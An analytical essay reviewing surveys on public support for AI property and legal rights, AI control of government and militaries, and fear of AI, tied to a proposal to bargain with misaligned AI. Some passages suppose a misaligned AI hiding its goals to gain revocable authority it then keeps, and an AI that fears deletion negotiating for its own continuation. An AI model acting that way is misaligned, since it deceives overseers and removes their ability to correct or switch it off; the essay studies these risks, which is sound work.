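The best figures on ownership come from an older paper, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020). It reports a survey of 1,270 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The survey took place after the European Parliament had discussed "electronic personalities" for robots, and two years before the release of ChatGPT. Participants rated a statement about each of eleven rights from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read a short message about who can hold legal rights, and then rated the rights again.

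| Right | Average before the message | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Pay for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
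| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

An average of −0.98 is almost exactly "somewhat disagree". The published figures imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so each average has a margin of error of about 0.07. Pay, nationality, lawsuits and contracts therefore scored about the same, and asset ownership scored slightly lower. Property, contracts and access to the courts are the rights that Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on most.

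Lima and colleagues included asset ownership because it would allow an AI to be punished financially, much as courts fine companies. But participants rated bare statements such as "assets can be possessed by robots", which gave no reason to want robots to own anything. Nothing in the list mentioned people getting anything in return. A person who saw no point in robots having money might think differently if the money bought the robot's cooperation.

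Respondents rejected copyright for AI less strongly than any other economic right, including the right to own things in general, even though a copyright is itself an asset and often a source of income. They rejected pay for work more strongly, so the difference is hard to explain by a belief that an AI can earn a reward by making something. Lima and colleagues suggest that people see a robot as something its owner has already bought, and don't want to bear any extra cost. A copyright doesn't directly cost the owner anything. If they are right, people might object less to a payment from an AI company's own funds than to a wage that customers have to cover.

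The sample was probably somewhat more favourable to AI rights than the US public. It was 48% liberal and only 28% conservative, and liberals gave higher ratings. It also included few people over 64, and participants under 35 were more favourable than older ones. Lima and colleagues repeated the experiment with 164 people whose gender, age and region matched the US population. They had to redesign the survey for a different platform, so the averages are not comparable. The order of the rights was similar, though, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two samples before the message (1 would be an identical order).

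### Property in the same group as votes

The law lets companies own property without giving them a vote, but the public may not make this distinction for machines. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021) adapted twenty rights to machines, drawing on human-rights treaties, a draft declaration on animal rights, company law and writing on robots. A right to food became access to energy, and a right to health became updates and maintenance. In April 2020, 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated each right from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support).

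A factor analysis divided eighteen of the rights into two groups. The first contained five "computing rights": to receive updates and maintenance, get energy, be free from abuse, develop new capabilities and process data. These averaged 5.11, above the midpoint of 4. The other thirteen, which de Graaf and colleagues called sociopolitical rights, averaged 3.43. They included the rights to vote, hold elected office, own property, earn fair wages and enter contracts.

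Each right's "loading" shows how closely answers about it follow answers about the sociopolitical group of rights as a whole. The loadings were 1.02 for voting, 1.01 for holding office, 0.93 for property, 0.67 for wages and 0.66 for contracts. They suggest that people who oppose votes for robots tend to oppose robot property too, and that the link is somewhat weaker for contracts. Loadings do not measure popularity, so property might still be more popular than votes.

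This is discouraging for Salib and Goldstein's argument from the precedent of companies. If people treat property and votes as one package, a proposal to give AI systems property rights could meet the same resistance as a proposal to let them vote.

The word "robot" may have caused the grouping. Nearly two-thirds of participants chose one of the two most humanlike pictures as closest to their idea of a robot, and a humanlike machine may bring citizenship to mind more readily than a trading program would. But Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in overall support between participants shown statements about "robots" and those shown statements about "AI programs".

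The grouping reappeared in a larger and more varied sample. A second paper by de Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), added 97 people from Europe and 142 from Asia, for a total of 439. Property was again in the sociopolitical group. About 80% of respondents agreed that robots should receive updates and energy, process the data they collect and not be abused.

The larger study also divided respondents into three groups by their answers. Americans were over-represented in the group most favourable to robot rights, and Europeans in the most sceptical group. The regional comparison is weak because the American answers were collected a year earlier than the others, the Asian respondents came from a different platform, and an English test excluded many of the Europeans. The researchers consider a cultural explanation premature.

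Beliefs about what robots will be able to do mattered more consistently. In the largest group, with 245 people, willingness to grant sociopolitical rights rose with the belief that robots would have emotions, which explained 19% of the variation. Among the 93 sceptics, the belief that robots would be able to think mattered more. These are correlations, and people who like robots may say yes to questions about both abilities and rights. Still, the results suggest that people may be less willing to grant rights to an AI they believe has no feelings.

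Both surveys included 21 possible reasons for granting robots rights, such as an ability to feel pain, superintelligence and a humanlike appearance. American respondents rated reasons connected with feelings and conscience 4.76 out of 7 on average for how convincing they were. A second group of reasons, which covered mental abilities but also "it is convenient to do so", averaged 3.64. None of the 21 reasons was that granting robots rights would make people safer or give them something in return. Salib and Goldstein expect that reason to be more persuasive, but neither survey tests this.

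### How firm the order is

In all these studies, people are more willing to protect AI from abuse or keep it running than to let it own property or take part in politics. The pattern is fairly robust across different kinds of respondent. de Graaf and colleagues sorted their American sample into four groups, and computing rights scored higher than sociopolitical rights in every one:

| Group | People | Computing rights (1–7) | Sociopolitical rights (1–7) |
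|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly aged under 30 | 25 | 6.10 | 5.65 |
| Mostly under 55, with knowledge of robotics | 83 | 5.91 | 4.23 |
| Little knowledge of robotics | 60 | 5.01 | 2.50 |
| Mostly 55 and older | 32 | 2.43 | 1.36 |

The youngest group's results warrant some caution because some of its 25 members may have agreed with statements regardless of their content. The group averaged above 4.9 on all nine of the survey's scales, including those on whether robots will have emotions.

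AI researchers are a partial exception to the pattern. They supported legal protection from harm by 57% to 19% but narrowly opposed computing rights, so upkeep does not always rank with protection. Researchers may have paid more attention to the word "self-development", which to them describes a real safety problem.

Lima and colleagues found that support for the right against cruelty fell when the statement used the word "right". The published effect size implies a drop of at least half a point on their scale, so the average for that version was probably around −0.2, although the overall average was positive. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to AI is wrong but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. Unlike "robots should not suffer abuse", the statement "robots have a right not to suffer abuse" makes the robot a holder of rights.

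The biggest exception is the right to life, which seems to belong with the protections but scored −0.96, almost as low as asset ownership. One version of the statement, "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", used a type of wording that scored even lower than the other two. In de Graaf and colleagues' list, the right "not to be terminated indefinitely" also belonged with votes and property rather than with upkeep.

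A wish to keep control over AI seems to explain these results better than a simple preference for protections. People can avoid kicking a robot and keep it charged without giving up any power over it. A ban on switching it off would remove their most basic form of control, and owning property would give the AI its own resources. The right to develop new capabilities doesn't fit this explanation well, because it belongs to the computing group even though it could reduce human control. Respondents may have thought of it as a software update.

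This matters for any deal with an AI that fears deletion. A law against ever switching it off would probably be very unpopular. A developer's promise to store a copy and perhaps run it again later would leave people in control in the meantime, but none of these surveys included a question about that kind of promise.

The evidence does not settle whether the public accepts economic rights for AI more readily than political ones. Lima and colleagues did not ask about voting, but their participants rated nationality, which often brings a vote, slightly above asset ownership. The Bulgarian respondents rejected both property and voting rights.

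### What a 90-second message can change

Lima and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence on whether people would change their minds about AI ownership. Its design had several layers, all of which the researchers varied at random:

1. Each participant saw statements about either "robots" or "AI programs", and half of the participants saw the words "fully autonomous" in front.
2. Each of the eleven statements used one of three phrasings. A direct one was "Robots should receive payment for their work." The explicit version said that robots should have "the right" to be paid. An indirect version made the machine the object, as in the statement about turning off AI programs.
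3. Participants read one of four messages, on six to nine cards. A question then checked whether they had understood it, and anyone who got it wrong had to read the cards again.
4. They rated all eleven rights a second time, with newly drawn phrasings.

The four messages explained different things. The effect sizes below are the average change divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

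| Message | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, a river in New Zealand and other non-humans already hold legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law does not require a legal person to be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about the requirements for legal personhood | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

The message about companies and other non-humans raised the average rating by 0.41 points, as if 41 of every 100 answers had moved one step up the five-step scale. Its effect was larger for the rights a deal would require (0.60 for lawsuits, 0.58 for contracts and 0.55 for assets). If this group started from the overall average, its rating for asset ownership would have ended at about −0.43, which is still opposition. Across all four messages, about one in six participants who had opposed AI rights overall came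 to support them.

The study had no control group that answered twice without reading a message, so some of the change could come from answering the questions a second time. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Lima and colleagues think this effect was minimal, partly because the changes were so consistently positive. But all four messages favored AI rights, so participants who wanted to please the researchers would also have become more positive.

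The differences between the messages are better evidence. Answers changed by 0.41 after the message about non-humans and by 0.13 after the one about women, slaves and children. Everyone answered twice, so repetition alone can't explain the gap of 0.28. The content of the message had an effect, although perhaps a rather mechanical one. The cards explained that companies can sue and make contracts, and minutes later participants were more willing to let an AI do the same.

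The experiment can't show how long the change would last, because nobody questioned the participants again. They spent an average of 98 seconds on the cards, and half finished the whole survey in under six minutes. They also saw no opposing arguments. In a public debate, someone would soon point out that companies, unlike a misaligned AI, answer to people. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their messages were mostly one-sided and recommend testing opposing arguments, such as the threats AI rights might create.

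Phrasing also affected support, which is another reason to doubt that the first answers were firm. Participants were much more favourable to the indirect statement "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" than to the direct or explicit versions. The effect size was at least 0.46, about as large as that of the best message on the same right. Part of the difference may come from the word "can", which makes the statement sound like a description of the law rather than a proposal to change it. The explicit phrasing got the most support for pay and copyright, so campaigners could not rely on one phrasing for every right. The words "fully autonomous" slightly increased support, even though many people in Dreksler and colleagues' survey opposed autonomy for AI. Lima and colleagues' survey described the machine as autonomous and did not ask participants to decide whether to grant it autonomy.

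A stronger test would split participants into four groups, give them the case for letting AI systems own property, the case against, both, or neither, and question everyone again a month later. If the group that read both cases still rated AI ownership higher than the group that read neither, that would be reasonable evidence that public opposition can soften.

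## Polls on giving AI political authority

Surveys covering each right separately suggest that most people would refuse AI systems a vote, property and freedom from human control. In a late 2025 Rasmussen Reports poll that seems to contradict these surveys, 41% of likely American voters under 40 said they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions.

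The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, sponsored the poll. Rasmussen questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 from 31 October to 2 November 2025. It also asked about letting an AI determine people's rights and control all of the world's largest militaries. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full answers:

| Power given to an AI | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
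|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 20% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| Determining individual rights | 15% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| The largest militaries | 15% | 20% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters on every question, by 49% to 41% on policy, 56% to 36% on rights and 56% to 35% on the militaries. Opponents also felt more strongly. On policy, 34% were strongly opposed and 20% strongly in favour. Strong opponents are the most likely to try to reverse a decision to give AI this authority. The Washington Times (2025) reported opposition of six in ten or more, which is too high unless people who were not sure are counted as opponents.

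Rasmussen Reports also published the answers by ideology:

| Group | People | Policy: support | Policy: oppose | Rights: support | Militaries: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 509 | 55% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate | 460 | 45% | 45% | 34% | 33% |
| Liberal | 446 | 28% | 65% | 25% | 24% |

Most young conservatives would accept rule by an AI, which is surprising because liberals were more favourable in Lima and colleagues' experiment on AI rights. The gap between the parties is also oddly small. Conservatives and liberals are 27 points apart, but 46% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats support AI control of policy.

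### The wording of the questions

Each question began with a reason to want change. The policy question mentioned advances in AI, then many Americans' unhappiness with government officials, agencies and politicians. The rights question began with dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and the question on the militaries began with ongoing wars, including the one in Ukraine. None gave an argument against the proposal or explained who would build the AI or whether people could take the power back.

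All three questions also included the condition "if AI continues to improve", with no limit on the improvement. A respondent could reasonably have imagined a wise, fair and incorruptible system and said yes to that. The military question also gave the purpose as reducing deaths from war. It covered every country's largest forces, so some supporters may have been thinking more of an end to war than of an American army under a machine's command.

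An experiment on hiring suggests that these openings affected people's answers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI. Hiring is very different from government, so the experiment can't show how many points the complaints added to Heartland's figures, but they probably added some. Rasmussen could have measured the effect by leaving out the opening sentences for a random half of the sample.

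### Who answered

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a "telephone and online survey". According to the company's *Methodology*, it uses a recorded voice to call randomly selected phone numbers, reaches members of a panel through an online tool, and weights the answers by age, race, gender, party and other factors. Its *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* specifies that the calls go to landlines and that internet panels help reach younger people.

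Few Americans under 40 have a landline, so most of these respondents probably came from the internet panels. Rasmussen picks panel members at random, but that doesn't produce a probability sample if the panel consists of volunteers, as most internet panels do. The poll's stated margin of error of 3 points is therefore only a rough guide.

Opt-in polls attract people who answer falsely to finish quickly and collect a reward. Many of them claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly to get past screening questions. In a 2022 opt-in poll, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is close to zero (Pew Research Center, 2024).

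Pew also asked its own probability sample some questions from a December 2023 opt-in poll, with the same wording. Among adults under 30, 20% in the opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's sample. On abortion, 48% of that age group in the opt-in poll wanted it always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

The newest figures come from Mercer (2026), *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, which reports a Pew test on 11,114 opt-in respondents. In November 2024 Pew asked them four trap questions that practically nobody could truthfully answer yes to. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four. In a separate check, 7% of all respondents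 and 10% of those who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much false answers could have added to Heartland's 41%. If b percent of respondents answered falsely, and all of them said they supported AI control of policy, then support among everyone else would be (41 − b)/(100 − b).

| False respondents | Source of the figure | Support among the rest |
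|---|---|---|
| 7% | Habitual yes-sayers in Pew's test | 37% |
| 18% | People who fell for a trap question | 28% |
| 32% | Pew's gap on abortion, if false answers caused all of it | 13% |

The gap on the Holocaust question also implies that about 18% of answers were false. At that rate, false answers would explain about a third of the support for AI rule and leave 28%. They could explain most of it only if Rasmussen's sample had as many false answers as the abortion figures suggest, and some of the abortion gap may have other causes. The calculation also assumes that every false respondent chose support, which maximizes their estimated effect.

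Rasmussen's breakdown suggests that some people answered carelessly. Of the 676 people who said they had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 13% also said they strongly approved of Donald Trump's work as president. That is about 88 people, or 6% of the sample. A few may have changed their minds within a year, but "Harris" and "strongly approve" were also the first answers listed for those two questions, and Mercer notes that inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top. "Strongly support" was listed first for all three AI questions.

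Support for AI control of policy was also highest in the groups that false respondents tend to say they belong to. It was 59% among Hispanic respondents, compared with 33% among white respondents, and about 50% among under-30s, compared with 27% among those aged 35 to 39. It reached 70% among the 86 people who said they had not finished high school. Mercer warns against concluding from this kind of pattern that young or Hispanic people are poor survey-takers, since the false respondents are probably lying about belonging to those groups. There may also be real differences between age groups. The 27% among people in their late thirties is harder to attribute to false answers, so some of the support is probably sincere.

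A probability sample gives a much lower figure for a related question. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 60% of adults surveyed in June 2025 wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, while 27% wanted it to have a role, including 4% who wanted a big one. Adults under 40 are more than a third of the adult population, so even if everyone who wanted a big role was under 40, they would make up at most about 12% of that age group, far below 41%.

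Part of this difference must come from the questions. Pew asked what role AI should play, without complaining about politicians or asking people to assume that AI keeps improving. Someone could want no AI in government today and still accept a much better system later. Likely voters also differ from adults in general. Still, the comparison is good reason to doubt that two in five young Americans want to be governed by an AI.

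### Distrust of politicians

Heartland attributes the result to young people's loss of faith in institutions. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, said that many of them see government as so broken that putting AI in charge could hardly make it worse. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, similarly told The Washington Times that the result showed dissatisfaction with human government but did not show optimism about technology.

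In *Ad Machina*, a survey experiment from the summer of 2024, researchers asked roughly 2,500 Americans whether an AI should set the base interest rate instead of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some people that a president of their own party had appointed Powell and tell others that a president of the opposing party had.

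*Ad Machina* reports that support for the AI was higher when the other party's president had appointed Powell. Among people whose view of Powell's party changed because of the information, the estimated increase was more than 45%. The researchers had expected this because an AI can look less partisan than an official from the other side. Distrust of whoever holds office can therefore create demand for AI decisions, at least on a technical matter like interest rates.

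That mechanism does not fit the Heartland poll very well, though. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress in November 2025, so Democrats should have been keener to replace human lawmakers. But 35% of Harris voters supported AI control of policy, compared with 48% of Trump voters. Support was 57% among people who strongly approved of the president and 24% among those who strongly disapproved. Kendal says conservatives are more cynical about institutions and more open to radical reform. That is possible, since a person can admire the president and despise Congress. Careless answers would produce the same pattern, because anyone who always picked the first option would be counted as a strong Trump supporter who wants AI control of policy.

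### Replacing legislators in Europe

IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reported on a survey of eight European countries, conducted before ChatGPT existed. A quarter of respondents wanted AI rather than politicians to make important decisions about running their country, and the share was about a third in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Diego Rubio, who directed the university centre behind the survey, thought the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Seventy percent of respondents also believed that new technologies would do more harm than good unless society controlled them properly.

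Two years later, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51% of Europeans and 31% of Britons supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. According to NBC Washington, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. The question was milder than the headline because people could say yes whether they would hand over a tenth of the seats or all of them.

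In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against. The survey polled about 250 people per country, so each national figure has a margin of error of around 6 points. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) puts opposition at 69% in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. The British figures for and against add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not choose "don't know". If the same was true in the United States, 40% of Americans were in favour in 2021. In that case, Heartland's 41% in 2025 may reflect how people answer questions of this type more than a new mood among the young.

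The ranking of countries also changed. The Netherlands, Germany and Britain were more favourable than the European average in 2019 and less favourable in 2021. The two questions were different, but the ranking would probably have been more consistent if people had settled views on AI rule. Many respondents may have had no view before being polled. Britain was deadlocked over leaving the European Union in 2019, so some of its support for AI that year may have reflected frustration with Parliament.

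Later research finds the same mix of openness and doubt. In IE University's 2024 survey of 3,006 people in ten European countries, 34% of young respondents would trust an AI app to vote for them, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* (2024). Yet 67% of all respondents feared that AI would manipulate elections. König's *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2023) found Germans sceptical overall about AI in politics. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes people surveyed in Britain and Japan as open to legislators using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to letting machines make decisions.

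AI candidates have done badly in actual elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists several attempts at AI representatives, including SAM in New Zealand and Leader Lars in Denmark, and concludes that they got more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections. Novelty candidates of every kind tend to lose, so these results are only modest evidence against the polls.

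### How large a share of power

In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Haesevoets and colleagues studied how British people would divide power over public decisions between humans and AI. Across three studies, participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise these people rather than decide by itself, and they considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

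*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that in a 2024 study, which appears to be the same one, more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much power the public would accept AI having. But the researchers proposed the split, so participants who approved of it didn't necessarily consider 25% ideal.

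A quarter of the weight can also give an AI more than a quarter of the power. In a 100-seat parliament where an AI controlled 25 seats as a block and politicians held the other 75, the AI could pass any measure that 26 politicians supported, just over a third of them. Without the AI's support, a measure would need 51 of the 75. The AI would therefore decide the outcome whenever the politicians were almost evenly divided. The effect is smaller if the weights apply to a number such as a budget. If politicians wanted to spend $100 million and the AI wanted to spend $200 million, the result would be $125 million. Few participants are likely to have considered this difference.

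*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) also found that people rate decisions shared by humans and AI as more legitimate than decisions by AI alone. In an online experiment, the researchers varied how much algorithms contributed to European Union policy and measured three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens have a say, whether the process is good and whether the results are good. Existing arrangements scored highest on citizens' say. Shared decisions matched them on process and results, while decisions by AI alone scored lowest on all three.

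### Authority on loan

All these polls are about delegation, in which people hand decisions to an AI because they expect it to decide for people's benefit. The Heartland question on the militaries explicitly included such a purpose, and *Ad Machina* started from the idea that an AI might have fewer political motives than an official. In a negotiated transfer, by contrast, an AI would receive power or resources in exchange for something and use them for its own ends.

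A client who lets a manager invest her savings still owns the money. He has to act in her interest, and she can dismiss him. His fee is different, because he can spend it as he likes and she can't demand it back. People are probably more willing to lend an AI authority if they can take it back. But a deal with an AI would have to work like the fee, because it would fail if people could take back what they gave.

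The Heartland poll may be consistent with the finding that 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, because someone might regard even a governing AI as a tool if people could still switch it off.

Support for lending authority to an AI can't be counted as support for transferring authority to it, and the two may even conflict. For example, a voter who wants an AI in charge because it seems neutral would lose that reason if they learned it had goals of its own.

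The polls are more relevant to what an AI could get without a deal. A misaligned system that hid its goals could accept authority that voters believed they could take back. If it then controlled the largest militaries, as 35% of Heartland's respondents would allow, people might be unable to do so. If the public is more willing to delegate, such an AI has less need to bargain, and people would have to offer it more to make a deal worthwhile.

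## Polls on risk, human control and who should own AI's wealth

The safety case for paying a misaligned AI depends on the harm it could do if people refused. Most Americans see AI as dangerous in some way. In polls from autumn 2026, majorities thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Fear could make people more willing to bargain with AI, or it could make them want to stop its development so that no bargain is needed.

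### What Americans are afraid of

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Respondents came from a probability panel and were interviewed from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the margin of error is 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

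In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that a clear majority already thought AI could threaten civilisation. The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly has been fairly steady during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put it at 71% in early May. The AP-NORC poll put it at 64% in September, after a summer in which policymakers compared OpenAI's rogue agents to *Terminator 2*. These figures are only roughly comparable because the answer options differed. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for nearly everyone, so some people without a view may have chosen "about right".

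In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%) and of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%). The poll ran from 9 to 13 October 2026, used a probability panel and had a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that went to half the sample.

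The last of these is probably closer to a fear of dependence than to a fear of AI taking control, although it sounds like the latter. People can lose the ability to plan a holiday or write a letter without a chatbot even if the chatbot always obeys them. A deal with a misaligned AI wouldn't prevent that or save many jobs. Extinction is closer to what a deal is meant to prevent, though some respondents may have been thinking of people using AI to make weapons.

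Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults more directly how concerned they were about "AI systems acting in ways that humans can no longer control or shut down". Forty-six percent were very concerned, 39% somewhat concerned and 15% not at all. Nearly the same share, 47%, were very concerned about job losses. Loss of control is therefore a mainstream worry, but it doesn't stand out among several others.

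### How much the fear weighs with people

Some voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% of respondents did both, while 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

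A person who firmly expected extinction would presumably rank it above the price of petrol. Some of the 27% may have answered without having a real opinion, and others may expect extinction so far in the future that this year's problems seem more pressing. Others may believe in the danger but see no point in voting about it. The figure therefore doesn't show that 27% of voters would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk.

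People also tend to see AI as a bigger threat to society than to themselves. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. In Verasight's survey, 48% worried about losing control over decisions affecting their own lives, while 62% in the October poll saw a high risk of people in general losing the ability to decide for themselves. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the questions were worded. A voter who thinks AI will mostly hurt other people has less reason to give up anything of her own for a deal.

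Age has opposite effects in different polls. In October, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people over 40. But in Verasight's survey, only 34% of under-30s were very concerned about AI that people can't shut down, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Careless answers from young respondents could account for some of this, since Verasight recruits partly through online advertising. Another possible explanation is that young people dislike what AI is doing to jobs and friendships but are less troubled by the prospect of losing control of it. If so, the main argument for a deal is less persuasive to the generation that would live with the deal longest.

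### Keeping AI under human control

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control.

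Almost nobody would argue against "human control" as a broad phrase, but it also has strong support in narrower questions. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. That is hard to reconcile with the Heartland poll of younger voters, in which 35% supported AI control of the largest militaries, though the wording of that question mentioned reducing deaths from war. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that people were more open to AI assisting with important decisions than making them alone.

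The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed questions on control. The survey covered 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Agreement bias probably raised both figures, since respondents were asked to agree or disagree with statements, but it can hardly explain the 80-point lead on the off switch.

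People could keep an off switch and still make some kinds of deals with an AI. For example, trustees could hold a payment for the AI and be required to spend it on something the AI values, such as research into prime numbers, even after someone switches the AI off. An AI that mainly wanted to keep running would have much less reason to accept a deal, because someone could switch it off at any moment. Handing over most future resources would be even harder to reconcile with what these voters say they want, because people would then depend on the AI's goodwill even if the switch still worked.

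### What happens when people have to choose

Most questions about AI policy mention no drawbacks, but the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two policies and, in most cases, gave the strongest objection to each. "Standards" below means compulsory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents who chose neither policy were not sure.

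| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A local data centre with AI rules, or none | 47% | 38% |
| A local data centre with AI rules, or one without | 73% | 6% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards. Most people who chose the ban in the first case evidently wanted some protection and chose the only kind offered. But the standards option had an advantage because its description included the attractive aims of preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. A fair description of what the rules would cost consumers might have narrowed its lead.

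The data-centre questions come closest to offering respondents a bargain. Support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the data centre came with safety rules and job protections such as worker retraining. Many people will apparently accept something they dislike if it comes with protections. But the AI Policy Institute overstates this support when it says that majorities of both parties accept a local data centre with guardrails. Its figures, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, appear to come from the question in which the only alternative was a data centre without rules. When respondents could reject the data centre altogether, 47% accepted it. In the October poll, which offered no conditions, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community.

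Answers to a poll question about a negotiated transfer would probably depend just as much on the alternative offered. Respondents might overwhelmingly say no to "Should an AI receive money?" but object much less if asked "Should an AI receive money, or should we risk a catastrophe?" Neither wording would be neutral, and both leave out realistic alternatives to a deal, such as slowing down, stricter testing and switching the system off, which many people would want to try first.

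They are also the kind of option that pollsters offer. The AP-NORC poll asked about pace and the government's priorities. The October poll asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and two-thirds said no. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue. None of these questions let respondents say that people should bargain with AI systems. Probably few respondents think so, but we can't confirm that from these polls.

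### Does fear favour a concession?

Greater fear of AI could make voters willing to give it a larger share in a deal. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy everything she values, and that a deal would cut this to 5%. Without the deal, she can expect to keep 90% of what she values. With it, she can expect to keep 95% of whatever remains after the AI receives its share, so she gains as long as that share is below about 5%. A more frightened voter thinks the risk is 30% and that a deal would cut it to 15%. By the same reasoning, he should accept any deal that gives the AI less than about 18%.

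The answer changes if they can also stop development. Suppose a halt would lose each of them 10% of what they value, through lost medicines and slower growth, but would reduce the risk to 2%. Each would be left with 98% of 90%, or about 88%. The first voter would still prefer a deal that required her to give up little, and would even choose to continue without a deal rather than stop. The second voter, who is more frightened, would choose the halt over any deal, because even a deal that required him to give up nothing would leave him with only 85%.

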